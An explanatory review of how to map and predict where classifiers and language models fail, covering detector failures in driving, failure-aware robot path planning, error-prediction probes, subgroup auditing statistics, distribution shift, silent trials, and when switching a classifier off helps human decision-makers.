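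An offer of autonomy counted as wrong if the detector made even one error in that image. By this standard, the figures imply that the older detector failed on 43% of images overall and the newer one on 51%. Where the appearance map offered autonomy at equal losses, they failed on 30% and 43%. The map picked out stretches of road where the detectors failed less often, but they still made errors in many of those images.

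Gurău and colleagues conclude that both maps led to fewer mistakes than always or never offering autonomy, but this depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.6 with equal losses, using the location map with the older detector led to the wrong decision on 53% of images, compared with 43% for always offering autonomy and 40% for the appearance map. The location map produced few wrong offers mainly because it produced few offers. With the older detector, the appearance map produced fewer errors of both kinds than the location map when the researchers fixed the share of the route driven autonomously at 30%, 50% or 70%.

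The appearance map helped the newer detector less, perhaps because changes in light affected that detector less. The researchers also suspect that the newer detector found some pedestrians the laser had missed, and those detections would have counted as errors. A location map can also capture effects of light that recur in the same place, such as images that are often too dark at a tunnel's entrance and too bright at its exit.

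### Why a driver could not use the raw output

The software made a separate decision for every image, so it could switch every few centimetres. With the newer detector and a threshold of 0.7, the average stretch between switches was 1 metre. The longest stretch of correct predictions was 55 metres, and the longest stretch of incorrect ones was 30 metres.

No driver could follow such instructions. Gurău and colleagues cite research showing that a person can take up to 15 seconds to resume control of a highly automated car and up to 40 seconds to stabilise it. At 30 km/h, a car travels 125 metres in 15 seconds and 333 metres in 40. It covers 1 metre in about an eighth of a second, and even the 55-metre stretch in about seven seconds.

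The researchers left this problem to future work. The system could make a single decision for a whole street, or switch only when the prediction has stayed the same for some distance. Either remedy would reduce accuracy somewhat, because a long stretch contains both good and bad places. The location map suits these remedies better, because the operator can smooth it before the journey and tell the driver where the handovers will happen.

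### Choosing a route that avoids the failures

If the car can predict where its detector will fail, it may be able to take another route. *Competence-Aware Path Planning Via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner that applies this idea to a wheeled robot. The robot's map is a set of places joined by links, each with an expected travel time and a probability of failure. The planner looks for the route with the lowest expected cost, including recovery from failures.

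Suppose a robot can cross a corridor in 60 seconds but has a 20% risk of getting stuck there, and each rescue takes 300 seconds. The expected time is 60 + 0.2 × 300 = 120 seconds. A detour of 100 seconds with a 1% risk has an expected time of 103 seconds, so the planner takes the detour and nobody has to take over from the robot in the corridor.

Earlier planners estimated the risk by counting past failures on each link, much as a performance record does. Such a robot has to fail in a corridor before it learns to avoid it, and its counts are useless in a new building. Rabiee and colleagues instead trained a neural network to recognise parts of an image where the robot's stereo cameras would misjudge distance, such as surfaces without texture. Further networks use these parts to predict whether the robot will fail. When an image suggests a risk, the planner updates the odds of failure on that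 link:

new odds = old odds × (odds suggested by the image / odds assumed at the start).

If the planner starts by assuming a 1% chance of failure and an image indicates 50%, the estimate rises to 50%. If the next image also indicates 50%, the estimate rises to 99%. This is reasonable if the images are independent evidence, but two views of the same blank wall could mislead the planner in the same way.

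In a simulated town that was not in the networks' training data, the system correctly predicted more than 70% of failures, both catastrophic ones, such as collisions, and those from which a person could rescue the robot. Most prediction errors involved causes of failure that looked very different from the training examples. The robot failed over 80% less often with this system than with a planner that counted past failures. A real robot also failed less often in tests in a maze and on a whole floor of a building.

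The researchers also trained a network to predict failures directly from whole images, without the step that looks for misjudged distances. It did about as well as the method that includes that step in the training environment, but much worse in a new one. An operator who moves a failure predictor to a new site should therefore test it there before relying on it.

### Predicting a disengagement seconds ahead

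Other methods give a warning during the journey. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) sorts them into methods that learn from past experience, look for inconsistencies in the output, or use the system's confidence. Methods that check outputs can usually work only after the system has run, but a method trained on past failures can work from the incoming image alone.

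In automated driving, a disengagement occurs when a person has to take over, either because the system has detected a malfunction or for safety. Developers who test automated cars in California must report disengagements, so there are many recorded examples to learn from. *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety* (2025) cites one accident for every 178 disengagements, though its totals of over 160,000 disengagement records and over 100 accident reports suggest that accidents may be rarer.

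In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, a thesis written with the carmaker BMW, Kuhn (2022) trained models on recordings of drives that did or did not end in a disengagement. A model using only the car's motion, such as its speed and steering angle, was 78.8% accurate. One using the car's planned path reached 79.6%, and one using camera images reached 85.1%. Combining all three gave 89.1%. When predicting seven seconds ahead, the combined model still detected more than 86% of disengagements, with false alarms on fewer than 15% of the uneventful sequences.

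Even so, most of the model's alarms could be false on the road, where disengagements are rare. If one sequence in 100 ended in a disengagement, 10,000 sequences would include 100 disengagements, and the model would catch about 86 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 15%, it would also raise 1,485 false alarms on the other 9,900 sequences. Only about 5% of all alarms would then be correct.

Seven seconds is also less than half of the 15 seconds a driver may need to resume control. It may be long enough for the car to slow down or for an attentive driver to get ready, but not for someone reading a book. Kuhn could accurately predict errors in individual parts of an image only up to half a second ahead.

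### Predicting a language model's errors from the question

Researchers can try to predict from the prompt alone whether a language model's answer will be correct. *IntroLM* (2026) states the goal as estimating P(ℓ = 1 | x), where x is the prompt and ℓ is 1 if the output meets a chosen standard, such as being correct. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite an informal test in which people predicted GPT-4's successes only slightly better than chance.

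The usual measure is again the AUC, which here shows how well a predictor ranks the questions the model gets right above those it gets wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect predictor scores 1.

One approach is to describe what each question demands. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science and understanding other people's beliefs. A language model rated 16,108 questions on each scale, from 0 to 5 or more. Another scale recorded how hard the answer was to guess. For each of 15 language models, the researchers trained a simple predictor on these ratings. They compared it with a predictor that used embeddings of the question's words and with a language model fine-tuned to predict success from the text.

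| Predictor | Familiar tasks (AUC) | New tasks (AUC) | New benchmarks (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

All three did well on questions like those in training. On whole benchmarks left out of training, the embeddings were no better than guessing, and the demand ratings performed best. The ratings also gave well-calibrated probabilities, with an average error of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks. The ratings' AUC fell most for models that reason at length before answering, which Zhou and colleagues attribute partly to a shortage of questions hard enough for those models to get wrong.

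Another approach uses a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, after it has read the question but before it writes anything. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded the activations at the last word of each question. They averaged the activations for questions the model went on to answer correctly, did the same for those it got wrong, and drew a line from one average to the other. A new question's score is the position of its activations along that line.

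For each of six models, this probe was trained on trivia questions. For the largest, Llama 3.3 70B, the AUC was 0.83 on other trivia and 0.88 on questions about which country a city is in. On school mathematics problems it was 0.50, which is chance, and no model's probe did better than about 0.60. For five of the six models, a predictor that used only the question's text did slightly better than the probe on trivia, but it was usually worse on other subjects. Training the probe on 160 questions was enough for robust performance, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of more than 48,000.

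Probes predict failure on mathematics better when they are trained on mathematics. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes on mathematics and coding problems, and most reached an AUC above 0.7. But prediction became harder as the model reasoned for longer. When they raised the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B from low to high, its accuracy on mathematics rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the probe's AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe recovered much of the loss, reaching 0.76. The activations encoded how hard people find a problem more clearly than how often the model would solve it, so a user who expects the model to fail on problems that people find hard may often be wrong.

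Lugoloobi and colleagues used the predictions to choose between models. For each problem, their software picks the model with the highest p − λc, where p is the model's predicted chance of success, c is its cost and λ is the weight given to cost. Much like the rule for the car, this weighs risk against cost. On one mathematics benchmark, the software matched the strongest model's accuracy at about 70% lower cost. An operator could add a person to the list of choices if they had an estimate of that person's accuracy.

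Probes need access to a model's activations, which companies rarely provide for their commercial models. Varshney, Surla and colleagues (*LLM Router*, 2026) avoided this problem by giving the question to an open model and using its activations to predict whether a closed model would answer correctly. This worked better than predictors based on the question's meaning.

Asking the model itself works less well. In the tests by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, the models' stated confidence mostly had an AUC between 0.5 and 0.7, although Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.91 on simple sums. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that language models predicted their own behaviour in evaluations only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.24, even when they saw the exact questions. When they were given a record of their past behaviour instead, the correlation was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for a different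 model that read the same record. An operator may therefore predict a model's behaviour better by giving a different model a record of its past behaviour than by asking the model itself.

### When the language model is the classifier

The same methods apply when a company uses a language model to sort customers' emails into complaints and other messages, and the results are easy to mark because each label is either right or wrong. But two features of classification make errors harder to predict than the best figures above suggest.

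With only two classes, the model will often be right by luck. For example, it might recognize 60 of 100 emails and guess on the other 40, getting 20 of them right. Even a predictor that identified every guess would have an AUC of only 0.875, because it could not separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoided multiple-choice questions for this reason, so their results may look better than a similar probe's would on emails.

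A classifier also does the same task every time, such as sorting emails. Zhou and colleagues used questions from 63 tasks, so a predictor can score well by learning which tasks a model is bad at, which is little help when there is only one task. Pacchiardi and colleagues came closer to this situation by testing 492 pairings of a language model with a text-based predictor on one multiple-choice benchmark, MMLU-Pro. Most of the predictors performed close to chance, and only a few had an AUC near 0.7.

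They also measured how many questions a system could accept while keeping its error rate below a limit. With a limit of 20%, the best pairings could accept a good share. The share dropped sharply at 10% and was close to zero below 5%. Shares were lower still on a different benchmark. A company that can tolerate one wrong label in five might find such a predictor useful, but one that can tolerate only one in 100 would have to withhold almost all its labels.

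Activations may predict failure better than the text does. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) describes two probes, one trained to find the correct option and one to predict which option the model will choose. The first probe was more accurate than the model's own answers, and the second was often more than 90% accurate at predicting the model's choice. If the two probes disagree about an email, the company could treat that as a warning. But if the company has enough labelled emails to train the first probe, it might do better to use that probe as the classifier.

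Predicting an error in advance is also harder than judging an existing answer, as *PIE* (2025) points out. The main advantage of predicting is that it saves the computation needed to produce the answer, but a one-word label takes little computation unless the model reasons at length first. The company could therefore run the model on every email, check the output for signs of error, and hide the doubtful labels.

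Advance prediction is more useful for planning if it can identify a kind of email that people can recognise, and the demand ratings could define one. If the model does badly on emails that require a high level of legal knowledge, the company can send all of them to a lawyer and estimate from past volumes how many lawyers it needs. As with Chen and colleagues' plain-language rules, software would have to assess each email first, and it could make mistakes.

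## How far can the map itself be trusted?

A reliability map rests on limited data, and its entries can be wrong. An operator may switch off a classifier that was doing well if the figure for a condition is too low, or leave it on where it does harm if the figure is too high. Some of these errors come from chance, because a group of cases can contain more mistakes than usual. Others appear when the cases change after the map is made, and some conditions are missing from the map.

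### Differences that arise by chance

In their experiments with PERFEX, Walraven and colleagues allowed groups of 100 cases and accepted splits on a five-point difference in accuracy, which can easily arise by chance. Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time under every condition, so there are no real differences to map. The measured accuracy of a group of 100 then has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or four points, and the difference between two such groups has a standard error of √(0.04² + 0.04²), or about 5.7 points. Two groups would therefore differ by at least five points about 40% of the time by chance.

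PERFEX also tries many splits and keeps the one with the largest difference. With 20 independent comparisons of this kind, the largest difference would exceed 12 points by chance about half the time. PERFEX's comparisons overlap, so 20 of them would produce a difference that large less often, but a table with several numerical features has hundreds of possible splits.

A search for weak groups favours those that also had bad luck in the data, so the data used to find a group will tend to exaggerate its weakness. *Measurement Under Selection* gives an example with 160 questions that required a language model to look up codes in linked tables. The researchers searched for error patterns in one half of the questions and checked them on the other. The error rate on questions that needed a long chain of lookups was 67 percentage points higher than on the rest in the first half, and 48 points higher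 in the second. Six patterns passed the check. The three largest gaps shrank in the second half, and the other three grew.

The remedy is to keep some labelled cases out of the search, measure every group again on those cases, and show the new figures on the map. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) describes the same procedure for hidden groups. The software finds the rule that defines a group, freezes it, and then evaluates the group on untouched data. Walraven and colleagues checked their maps on a second set of cases, but they averaged the sizes of the errors and ignored their signs, so their results don't show whether the worst groups had looked worse than they were.

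Fresh data does not remove the problem of testing many groups. If an analyst tests 100 groups with no real weakness at the usual 5% level, about five will look weak. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 100 groups is tested at the 0.05% level. This makes even one false finding unlikely, but it misses many real weaknesses. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported groups that are false. It ranks the groups by p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large. With n tests and a limit of q, it finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most kq/n, and reports the k groups with the smallest p-values.

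Siegl and colleagues combined both remedies in SubROC. They searched half of the data, then compared each group they found with 1,000 random groups of the same size and class balance from the other half. They applied a stricter variant of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the results.

Testing this cautiously can miss real weaknesses. *Measurement Under Selection* also includes simulations of small audits, each with 115 to 160 cases and one real weakness. When the weakness added 15 points to the error rate, the procedure confirmed it less than 10% of the time. It confirmed the weakness 80% of the time only when the difference was at least 36 points. To detect a five-point difference 80% of the time in a classifier that is around 80% accurate, an analyst would need roughly 1,000 cases in each group, ten times PERFEX's minimum. A condition's absence from a carefully tested map is therefore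 weak evidence that the classifier does well there.

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, deal with this by treating "shown to be bad" and "shown to be good" as separate findings. They flag a group if the evidence of poor performance is strong enough, and certify a group if they can put a limit on how badly the model does there. To certify many groups at once, their software repeatedly resamples the held-out data, scales the error in each group's estimate to allow for group size, and records the largest. The 95th percentile of those largest errors gives a safety margin that covers all the groups together. In one synthetic example with 4,000 cases, they bounded the model's performance on 1,275 overlapping ranges of a feature. The model's predictions should have contained the true value 90% of the time, and the bounds guaranteed at least 80.2% in every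 range one unit wide.

Cherian and Candès used a looser standard for flags, a 10% false discovery rate, arguing that a false flag does less harm than a false certificate. They applied it to 58 groups of defendants scored by COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, and flagged groups with false-positive rates at least five points above average. The looser standard is reasonable for an audit, but a false flag could be harmful if it leads someone to switch off a good classifier for a task that people do badly on their own. An operator would also have to decide what to do with groups that are neither flagged nor certified.

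Groups defined in words add another source of error, because software has to judge whether each case fits the description. *GH-ESD* (2025), which presents a method of searching for such groups among images, warns that a high error rate in a group may come from cases placed there by mistake. The method keeps a description only if errors become more common as images match it more closely. If "heavy snow" causes errors, the classifier should do worse on images of a blizzard than on images of a flurry.

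### When the cases change

Walraven and colleagues also tested maps built from different data than the classifier. They used artificial cases with one feature and two classes. Values in the first class clustered around 10 and those in the second around 13, both with a standard deviation of 2. The classifier chose the likelier class, so it switched from the first to the second at 11.5. They then built maps from data in which the second class had shifted to higher values by different amounts. The map's error was low when there was no shift and grew as the shift increased.

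Such a map can be badly misleading, even at a single value. At 12, the classifier chooses the second class, and in the original data it is right about 59% of the time. If the second class moves from 13 to 16, fewer of its members have values near 12, and that choice is right only about 18% of the time. An operator with a map made from the moved data would think the classifier was usually wrong at 12, when it was somewhat better than chance in the original data.

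Walraven and colleagues conclude that a map's data must come from the same distribution as the classifier's training data. Their experiment doesn't quite establish this, because it changed only the map's data and kept everything else the same. An operator needs a map that matches the cases the classifier is now used on. If a hospital adopts a classifier trained elsewhere, the best map comes from the hospital's own patients, however much they differ from those in the training data.

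Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a model or map and the cases it is now applied to. Some shifts leave a map's entries correct. Suppose night images rise from 20% to 40% of the guard's total, while the classifier stays 95% accurate by day and 70% by night. Overall accuracy falls from 90% to 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 85%, but both entries are still correct, and calculating the new overall accuracy requires no new labels. Importance weighting extends this idea by giving old labelled cases more weight if cases like them have become more common. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that this method assumes the relation between the features and the true labels has stayed the same.

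If that relation changes, the entries become wrong, and unlabelled data may not reveal this. Suppose the company that sorts its customers' emails decides that requests for refunds now count as complaints. The emails and the classifier's labels and confidence look the same as before, but more of the labels are wrong. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes this as a blind spot of monitoring by confidence. Alarms that watch the incoming data for changes can miss the problem too. They can also go off unnecessarily, because the shifts they detect may not affect performance at all, according to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of monitoring methods.

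### Estimating accuracy without labels

New labels are the best check on an old map, but they take time and money. The cheapest substitute is the classifier's own confidence. An average confidence of 0.9 on 1,000 new images gives an estimate of 900 correct predictions. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* that such estimates are too high when neural networks are overconfident, as they tend to be. Their tool, MOVAL, first uses labelled data to adjust the confidence scores until their average matches the true accuracy. It adjusts each class separately because a network trained on many benign images and few malignant ones is often too confident about the benign class and not confident enough about the malignant one. On real-world classification tasks, MOVAL's estimates had 43% less error than the best earlier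 methods' estimates.

*Suitability Filter* (2025) turns estimates of this kind into a test of whether a classifier is good enough for a new set of cases. The provider of the classifier has a labelled test set, and the user has only unlabelled data. Someone sets a margin m, the largest drop in accuracy that would be acceptable. The filter then works as follows:

1. For every case in both sets, it computes signals from the classifier's output, such as its confidence, that tend to differ between right and wrong labels.
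2. A second model, trained on labelled cases, converts the signals into an estimated probability that the label is right.
3. The filter averages these probabilities over each set, which gives p_test and p_user.
4. A statistical test compares p_user with p_test − m. If p_user is higher by more than chance would explain, the filter returns "suitable". Otherwise it returns "inconclusive".

Suppose p_test is 0.90 and m is 0.05, so the limit is 0.85. If each set contains 1,000 images and the estimated probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.15, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.007. To pass at the 5% level, p_user has to exceed the limit by about 0.011, so an average of 0.88 passes but 0.86 does not.

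The filter never returns "unsuitable". An inconclusive result can mean that accuracy has dropped too far or that there are too few cases to tell, so an operator who switches off the classifier after every inconclusive result will sometimes switch off a good one. Running the filter separately for each condition, with a correction for the number of tests, could keep a map up to date.

A false positive here is a result of "suitable" for a classifier whose accuracy has fallen by more than the margin. The test keeps the false-positive rate to 5% only if the estimated probabilities are right on average in both sets, or wrong by the same amount. If they overstate accuracy by b_test in the test set and b_user in the new data, the filter in effect uses a margin of

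m + b_user − b_test.

In the example, suppose the estimates are right for the test set but eight points too high for the new images. If their average is 0.88, the true accuracy is 0.80, and the filter returns "suitable" even though accuracy has dropped by twice the margin. The filter often overestimates accuracy on shifted data, and collecting more unlabelled images reduces the standard error but not the bias. Labelling 200 of the new images would give the classifier's accuracy on them to within about six points, which is enough to detect a bias of eight.

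*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) gives a clear example of a monitor that misses a decline. The researchers trained a model on data from the messaging service Telegram in January and used it unchanged until May. Their monitor calculated the error rate implied by the model's own confidence, which is the average of 1 minus the probability the model gave to its chosen class.

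| Month | Error implied by confidence | True error |
|---|---|---|
| January | 21.2% | 13.4% |
| February | 23.2% | 24.0% |
| March | 24.7% | 27.5% |
| April | 24.2% | 30.9% |
| May | 24.2% | 34.6% |

The true error rose by 21 points, while the monitor's score rose by three. A filter that relied on these scores alone, with a margin of five points, could have passed the model in May. In a second test, on Reddit data, the monitor ranked the periods better, but its score again rose by less than three points while the true error rose from 15.3% to 34.5%.

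Since such estimates can be wrong, their error bars need to account for more than the number of cases. In *Learning Prediction Intervals for Model Performance*, Elder, Arnold and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict the gap between a classifier's estimated and true accuracy. They simulated hundreds of shifts in each of 15 public datasets, for example by removing most cases with high values of one feature from the training data but leaving them in the new data, and recorded the gap for every shift. Of the clues the model used to predict the gap, the most useful kind was how easily another classifier could tell the training cases from the new ones. They tested the model each time on a dataset it had not learned from.

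Each interval was penalised for being too narrow or too wide. If δ is the actual error of the estimate and u is the distance from the estimate to either end of the interval, the penalty is α(δ − u) when the interval is too narrow and (1 − α)(u − δ) when it is too wide. With α = 0.9, an interval that is two points too narrow is penalised nine times as heavily as one that is two points too wide. For the main method of estimating accuracy, the learned intervals had an average penalty of 1.33, compared with 1.77 for the best simpler method. On a second, more realistic kind of shift, the penalties were 0.97 and 1.15.

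An operator could check whether even the lower end of such an interval is acceptable. But Elder and colleagues created all their shifts by selecting cases according to the cases' features. Each case kept its true label, so the relation between features and labels never changed. The intervals therefore give no protection against a change in that relation, such as the company's new definition of a complaint.

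Methods designed for one kind of system may do better. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026), the better of two methods estimated most error rates to within ten points of the true value. That is close enough to reveal a collapse in accuracy, but not to show which of two conditions is worse if their error rates differ by five points.

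### Conditions nobody recorded and cases unlike any seen

A figure on the map can be correct but average over a condition that matters. The security classifier is right 70% of the time at night, but that could be an average of 80% on dry nights and 40% on wet ones, if a quarter of the images come from wet nights. If nobody recorded the rain, PERFEX can't split on it. Slice discovery might still find the wet nights, but only if the condition leaves a trace in the images. Rain on the lens probably would, but a change in who chooses the cases might not.

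New kinds of case cause a different problem, because a decision tree puts every case into one of its groups. In one of Walraven and colleagues' artificial datasets, the rule "y above 10.96" has an accuracy of 0.72. A case with a y value of 1,000 would be given the same accuracy, with no warning that the figure was calculated without any such cases.

Nicora, Rios and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating pointwise reliability of machine learning prediction*, check for such cases one at a time. They apply two principles from earlier work. The density principle requires the new case to resemble the training data. If m is the number of features and m_x the number on which the case falls outside the range they derive from the training data, the score is

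1 − m_x/m.

With 20 features, a case out of range on three scores 0.85 on the density check. The local fit principle requires the classifier to have done well on the most similar known cases. A case counts as reliable only if it passes both checks. The density check considers each feature separately, so it can miss odd combinations. A patient who is 190 cm tall and weighs 45 kg would pass it if the training data included other tall patients and other light ones.

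The researchers compared the two principles with the classifier's own uncertainty, using records from intensive care. They trained a random forest only on men's records to predict which patients would die in hospital, then tested it on 3,166 patients, 72% of them women. Using the two principles, they marked the predictions for 1,424 patients as reliable, and all of these were right, though the paper's counts leave ten missed deaths out of both the reliable and unreliable groups. Using uncertainty, they marked 2,139 predictions as reliable, including those for 129 patients whose deaths the classifier had failed to predict.

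This result is less impressive than it looks, because only eight of the 1,424 patients died. Predicting survival for all of them would have been right 99.4% of the time. In the whole test, the classifier correctly predicted only 31 of the 478 deaths, and the checks mostly set aside the patients whose outcomes were hard to predict. The classifier was trained only on men, yet the checks marked its predictions as reliable for 44% of the women, almost the same share as for the men (47%).

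Uncertainty estimates failed more worryingly in a simulation where the researchers moved one class away from its training data. The estimates marked most of the misclassified new cases as reliable and many correctly classified ones as unreliable.

Per-case confidence and a map therefore tend to fail under different circumstances. Confidence is misleading when the classifier is confidently wrong about a whole kind of case, which a map can reveal if someone has labelled enough cases of that kind. The map is unreliable when a group mixes easy and hard cases or when its data are out of date. A developer can combine the two by measuring how often labels with a given confidence are right within each condition, but this requires enough cases for each combination of condition and confidence level. Neither helps much with a kind of case that is missing from the labelled data, and a check for unfamiliar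 cases only partly solves that problem.

### Evidence from a classifier that is switched off

An operator who acts on a map also changes the evidence that could correct it. Suppose a chance run of errors makes the classifier look bad in fog, so the operator switches it off whenever fog comes in. It then produces no more results in fog, and the mistake can last for years. If the map is too optimistic instead, the classifier stays on and people can notice its errors. Mistakes that make a classifier look bad therefore tend to outlast those that make it look good. A real weakness can also disappear unnoticed, for example after the company installs better lights.

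Shadow running avoids this by keeping the classifier on and recording its output without showing it to the people who make the decisions. Hospitals often do this before they start using a classifier. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, call it a silent or shadow trial and recommend it as a source of local evidence. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, for example, a British hospital trust ran software on chest X-rays, hid the results from radiologists and other clinicians, and reviewed them afterwards, so the output could not delay anyone's care or cause automation bias. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* notes that this stage has received less attention than algorithm development or formal clinical trials.

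*The silent trial* describes how shadow running exposed a failure in a model that used images to predict whether an infant's swollen kidney was obstructed. The model's AUC was 0.90 in development but 0.50, no better than guessing, when the researchers ran it silently on new patients. They traced the failure to changes in the infants' ages, the side of the obstructed kidney, and the image format. After they corrected for these, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets. The same procedure would suit a classifier that someone has switched off under one condition, though the published trials took place before the classifiers went into use.

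Shadow running still needs true labels, and the people doing the task may not supply them for the cases that matter most. If the hidden output is "malignant" but the doctor sees nothing to investigate, nobody orders a biopsy and the disagreement stays unresolved. Using the doctor's opinion as the true label would count every such case as the classifier's mistake. The organisation could instead have an expert check a random sample of cases, including some where nobody suspected anything.

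This is slow when the conditions are rare. To measure an accuracy of about 80% to within five points either way, the security company would need around 250 labelled images taken in fog, which might take several winters to collect. If it checked the results every week and switched the classifier back on after the first good one, it would repeat the mistake of choosing a result that may only be good by luck. It could avoid this by setting the number of images in advance or using a statistical test designed for repeated checks.

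Hiding the output also limits what the company or hospital can learn. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials to study how a model behaves in new circumstances, but prospective trials to find out whether it improves patients' outcomes. A classifier may be right 80% of the time in fog during a silent trial, and the guard may still do worse with its labels than without them.

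## When is it better to switch the classifier off?

The decision to switch a classifier off should depend on how well people do the task with it and how well the same people do without it. Poor accuracy under some condition is not enough reason, because those people may be even less accurate on their own, or they may be good at spotting the classifier's mistakes.

### The use-or-withhold threshold

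Four numbers determine which option is more accurate under a given condition:

- a is the classifier's accuracy.
- h is the human-alone baseline, the share of cases people get right without the classifier.
- p1 is the share they get right when they see a correct label.
- p0 is the share they get right when they see a wrong label.

With the classifier on, people's overall accuracy is

a × p1 + (1 − a) × p0.

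Using the classifier is better when this is greater than h. Subtracting p0 from both sides gives a × (p1 − p0) > h − p0. People normally do better with correct labels than with wrong ones, so p1 − p0 is positive, and dividing by it gives the threshold:

a > (h − p0) / (p1 − p0).

Suppose the guard classifies 80% of night images correctly without labels, 92% with a correct label and 50% with a wrong one. The threshold is (0.80 − 0.50)/(0.92 − 0.50) = 0.714, and the classifier's night accuracy is just below it, at 0.70. With the labels, the guard's accuracy is 0.70 × 0.92 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.794, against 0.80 without them. Switching the classifier off at night would therefore give six more correct decisions per 1,000 images.

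Now suppose a warning at dusk makes the guard more sceptical. The guard overrules a few more correct labels, so p1 falls to 0.88, but catches many more wrong ones, so p0 rises to 0.70. The threshold drops to 0.556 and the guard's accuracy with the labels rises to 0.826. If guards respond to a warning this way, the company should leave the classifier on.

Whether a classifier helps depends on how much its correct labels raise the guard's accuracy and its wrong labels lower it, as well as on how often it is right. Suppose a guard is right 80% of the time alone, 82% with a correct label and 50% with a wrong one. The classifier's accuracy must then exceed a threshold of about 94% to help, so a classifier that is right 90% of the time slightly lowers the guard's accuracy, to 78.8%. If wrong labels do no damage, even a poor classifier can help.

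Knowing how often people follow the labels is also not enough to decide whether to switch the classifier off, as *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) points out. Suppose a classifier labels two of three images correctly, and a guard follows two of the labels and overrules one. The guard gets all three decisions right (100%) by overruling the incorrect label, but only one right (33.3%) by overruling a correct label. In both cases, the classifier's accuracy and the guard's reliance on it are 66.7%.

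Many of the images that the classifier gets wrong will probably be harder for the guard too. Suppose the guard working alone is right on 86% of the images the classifier would label correctly and 66% of those it would label wrongly, or 80% overall. Then, in every 1,000 night images, the classifier's 700 correct labels add 42 correct decisions and its 300 wrong labels remove 48. At a brighter site, the classifier might be more accurate, but the guard might need it less, so the company has to measure all four numbers again for each condition.

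### How much evidence the choice needs

If the company's estimate of 70% night accuracy comes from 100 labelled images, the true figure could be anywhere from about 61% to 79%. The threshold of 71.4% is near the middle of that range, so 100 images are too few to determine whether to switch the classifier off at night. Using it would lower the guard's accuracy by more than four points if the true figure is 61%, and raise it by more than three if the true figure is 79%.

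It would take about 4,000 labelled images to tell whether the classifier's accuracy is 70% or 71.4%, and the threshold would still be uncertain. In a trial with 100 images, the guard would see only 30 wrong labels, so an estimate of 0.50 for p0 would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. The threshold would be 0.80 if the true p0 were 0.32, and 0.50 if it were 0.68.

Instead of using the formula, the company could have guards work with the labels on some nights and without them on others, chosen at random. MIT researcher Michelle Vaccaro recommends such experiments in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, with AI working alone as a third option. The company would need roughly 1,000 images in each group to detect a five-point difference in accuracy, or more if images from the same night tend to be alike. Detecting the difference between 80% and 79.4% would take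 about 70,000 in each. If the difference in accuracy is that small, the company would do better to choose based on cost.

### The costs of errors and of switching

Missing an intruder usually costs more than sending a patrol to look at a fox. Let π be the share of images that contain a person, C_M the cost of a miss and C_F the cost of a false alarm. If the labels lower the guard's miss rate by ΔM but raise the false-alarm rate by ΔF, using them is better when

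π × C_M × ΔM > (1 − π) × C_F × ΔF.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 night images contain a person. The guard misses 20 people and raises 180 false alarms when working alone, and misses 10 and raises 196 with the classifier's labels. These totals match the accuracies of 0.80 and 0.794. Although the labels slightly lower accuracy, they prevent 10 misses while adding 16 false alarms, so the classifier is worth using if a miss is more than 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm.

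The labels are harder to justify when people are rarer. If only 1% of images contain a person and the guard's error rates on each class stay the same, the labels prevent one miss per 1,000 images and cause about 18 extra false alarms. A miss would have to be about 18 times as bad as a false alarm for the labels to be worth using.

Rarity also makes a larger share of the classifier's alarms false, as it did with the ovarian tumours. People might then start to ignore true alarms too, which would lower p1.

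Switching the classifier off takes work, because someone has to notice the condition, tell the guard and perhaps bring in a colleague. In the original example, switching it off for a night of 200 images prevents 1.2 errors on average, and one muddled handover could cancel that benefit. The benefit is even smaller for a bank of fog that lasts 20 minutes.

### Options between on and off

A company that is unsure whether to use the classifier at night has options between showing every label and showing none, and the least disruptive is a warning. Too many warnings can cause alert fatigue, which Ray and Wilson (2026), in a review of medical alerts, define as the dismissal of alerts because they are excessive or irrelevant. One warning at dusk is less likely to cause this than a warning on every image. It also helps if the guard can check a doubtful label, for instance by turning on a floodlight.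 *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a dissertation on how people work with unreliable aids, describes experiments by Manzey and colleagues in which people ignored many alarms from an aid that was often wrong. They ignored far fewer once they could check the alarms against further information, but checking takes time, and people with a heavier workload went back to ignoring alarms.

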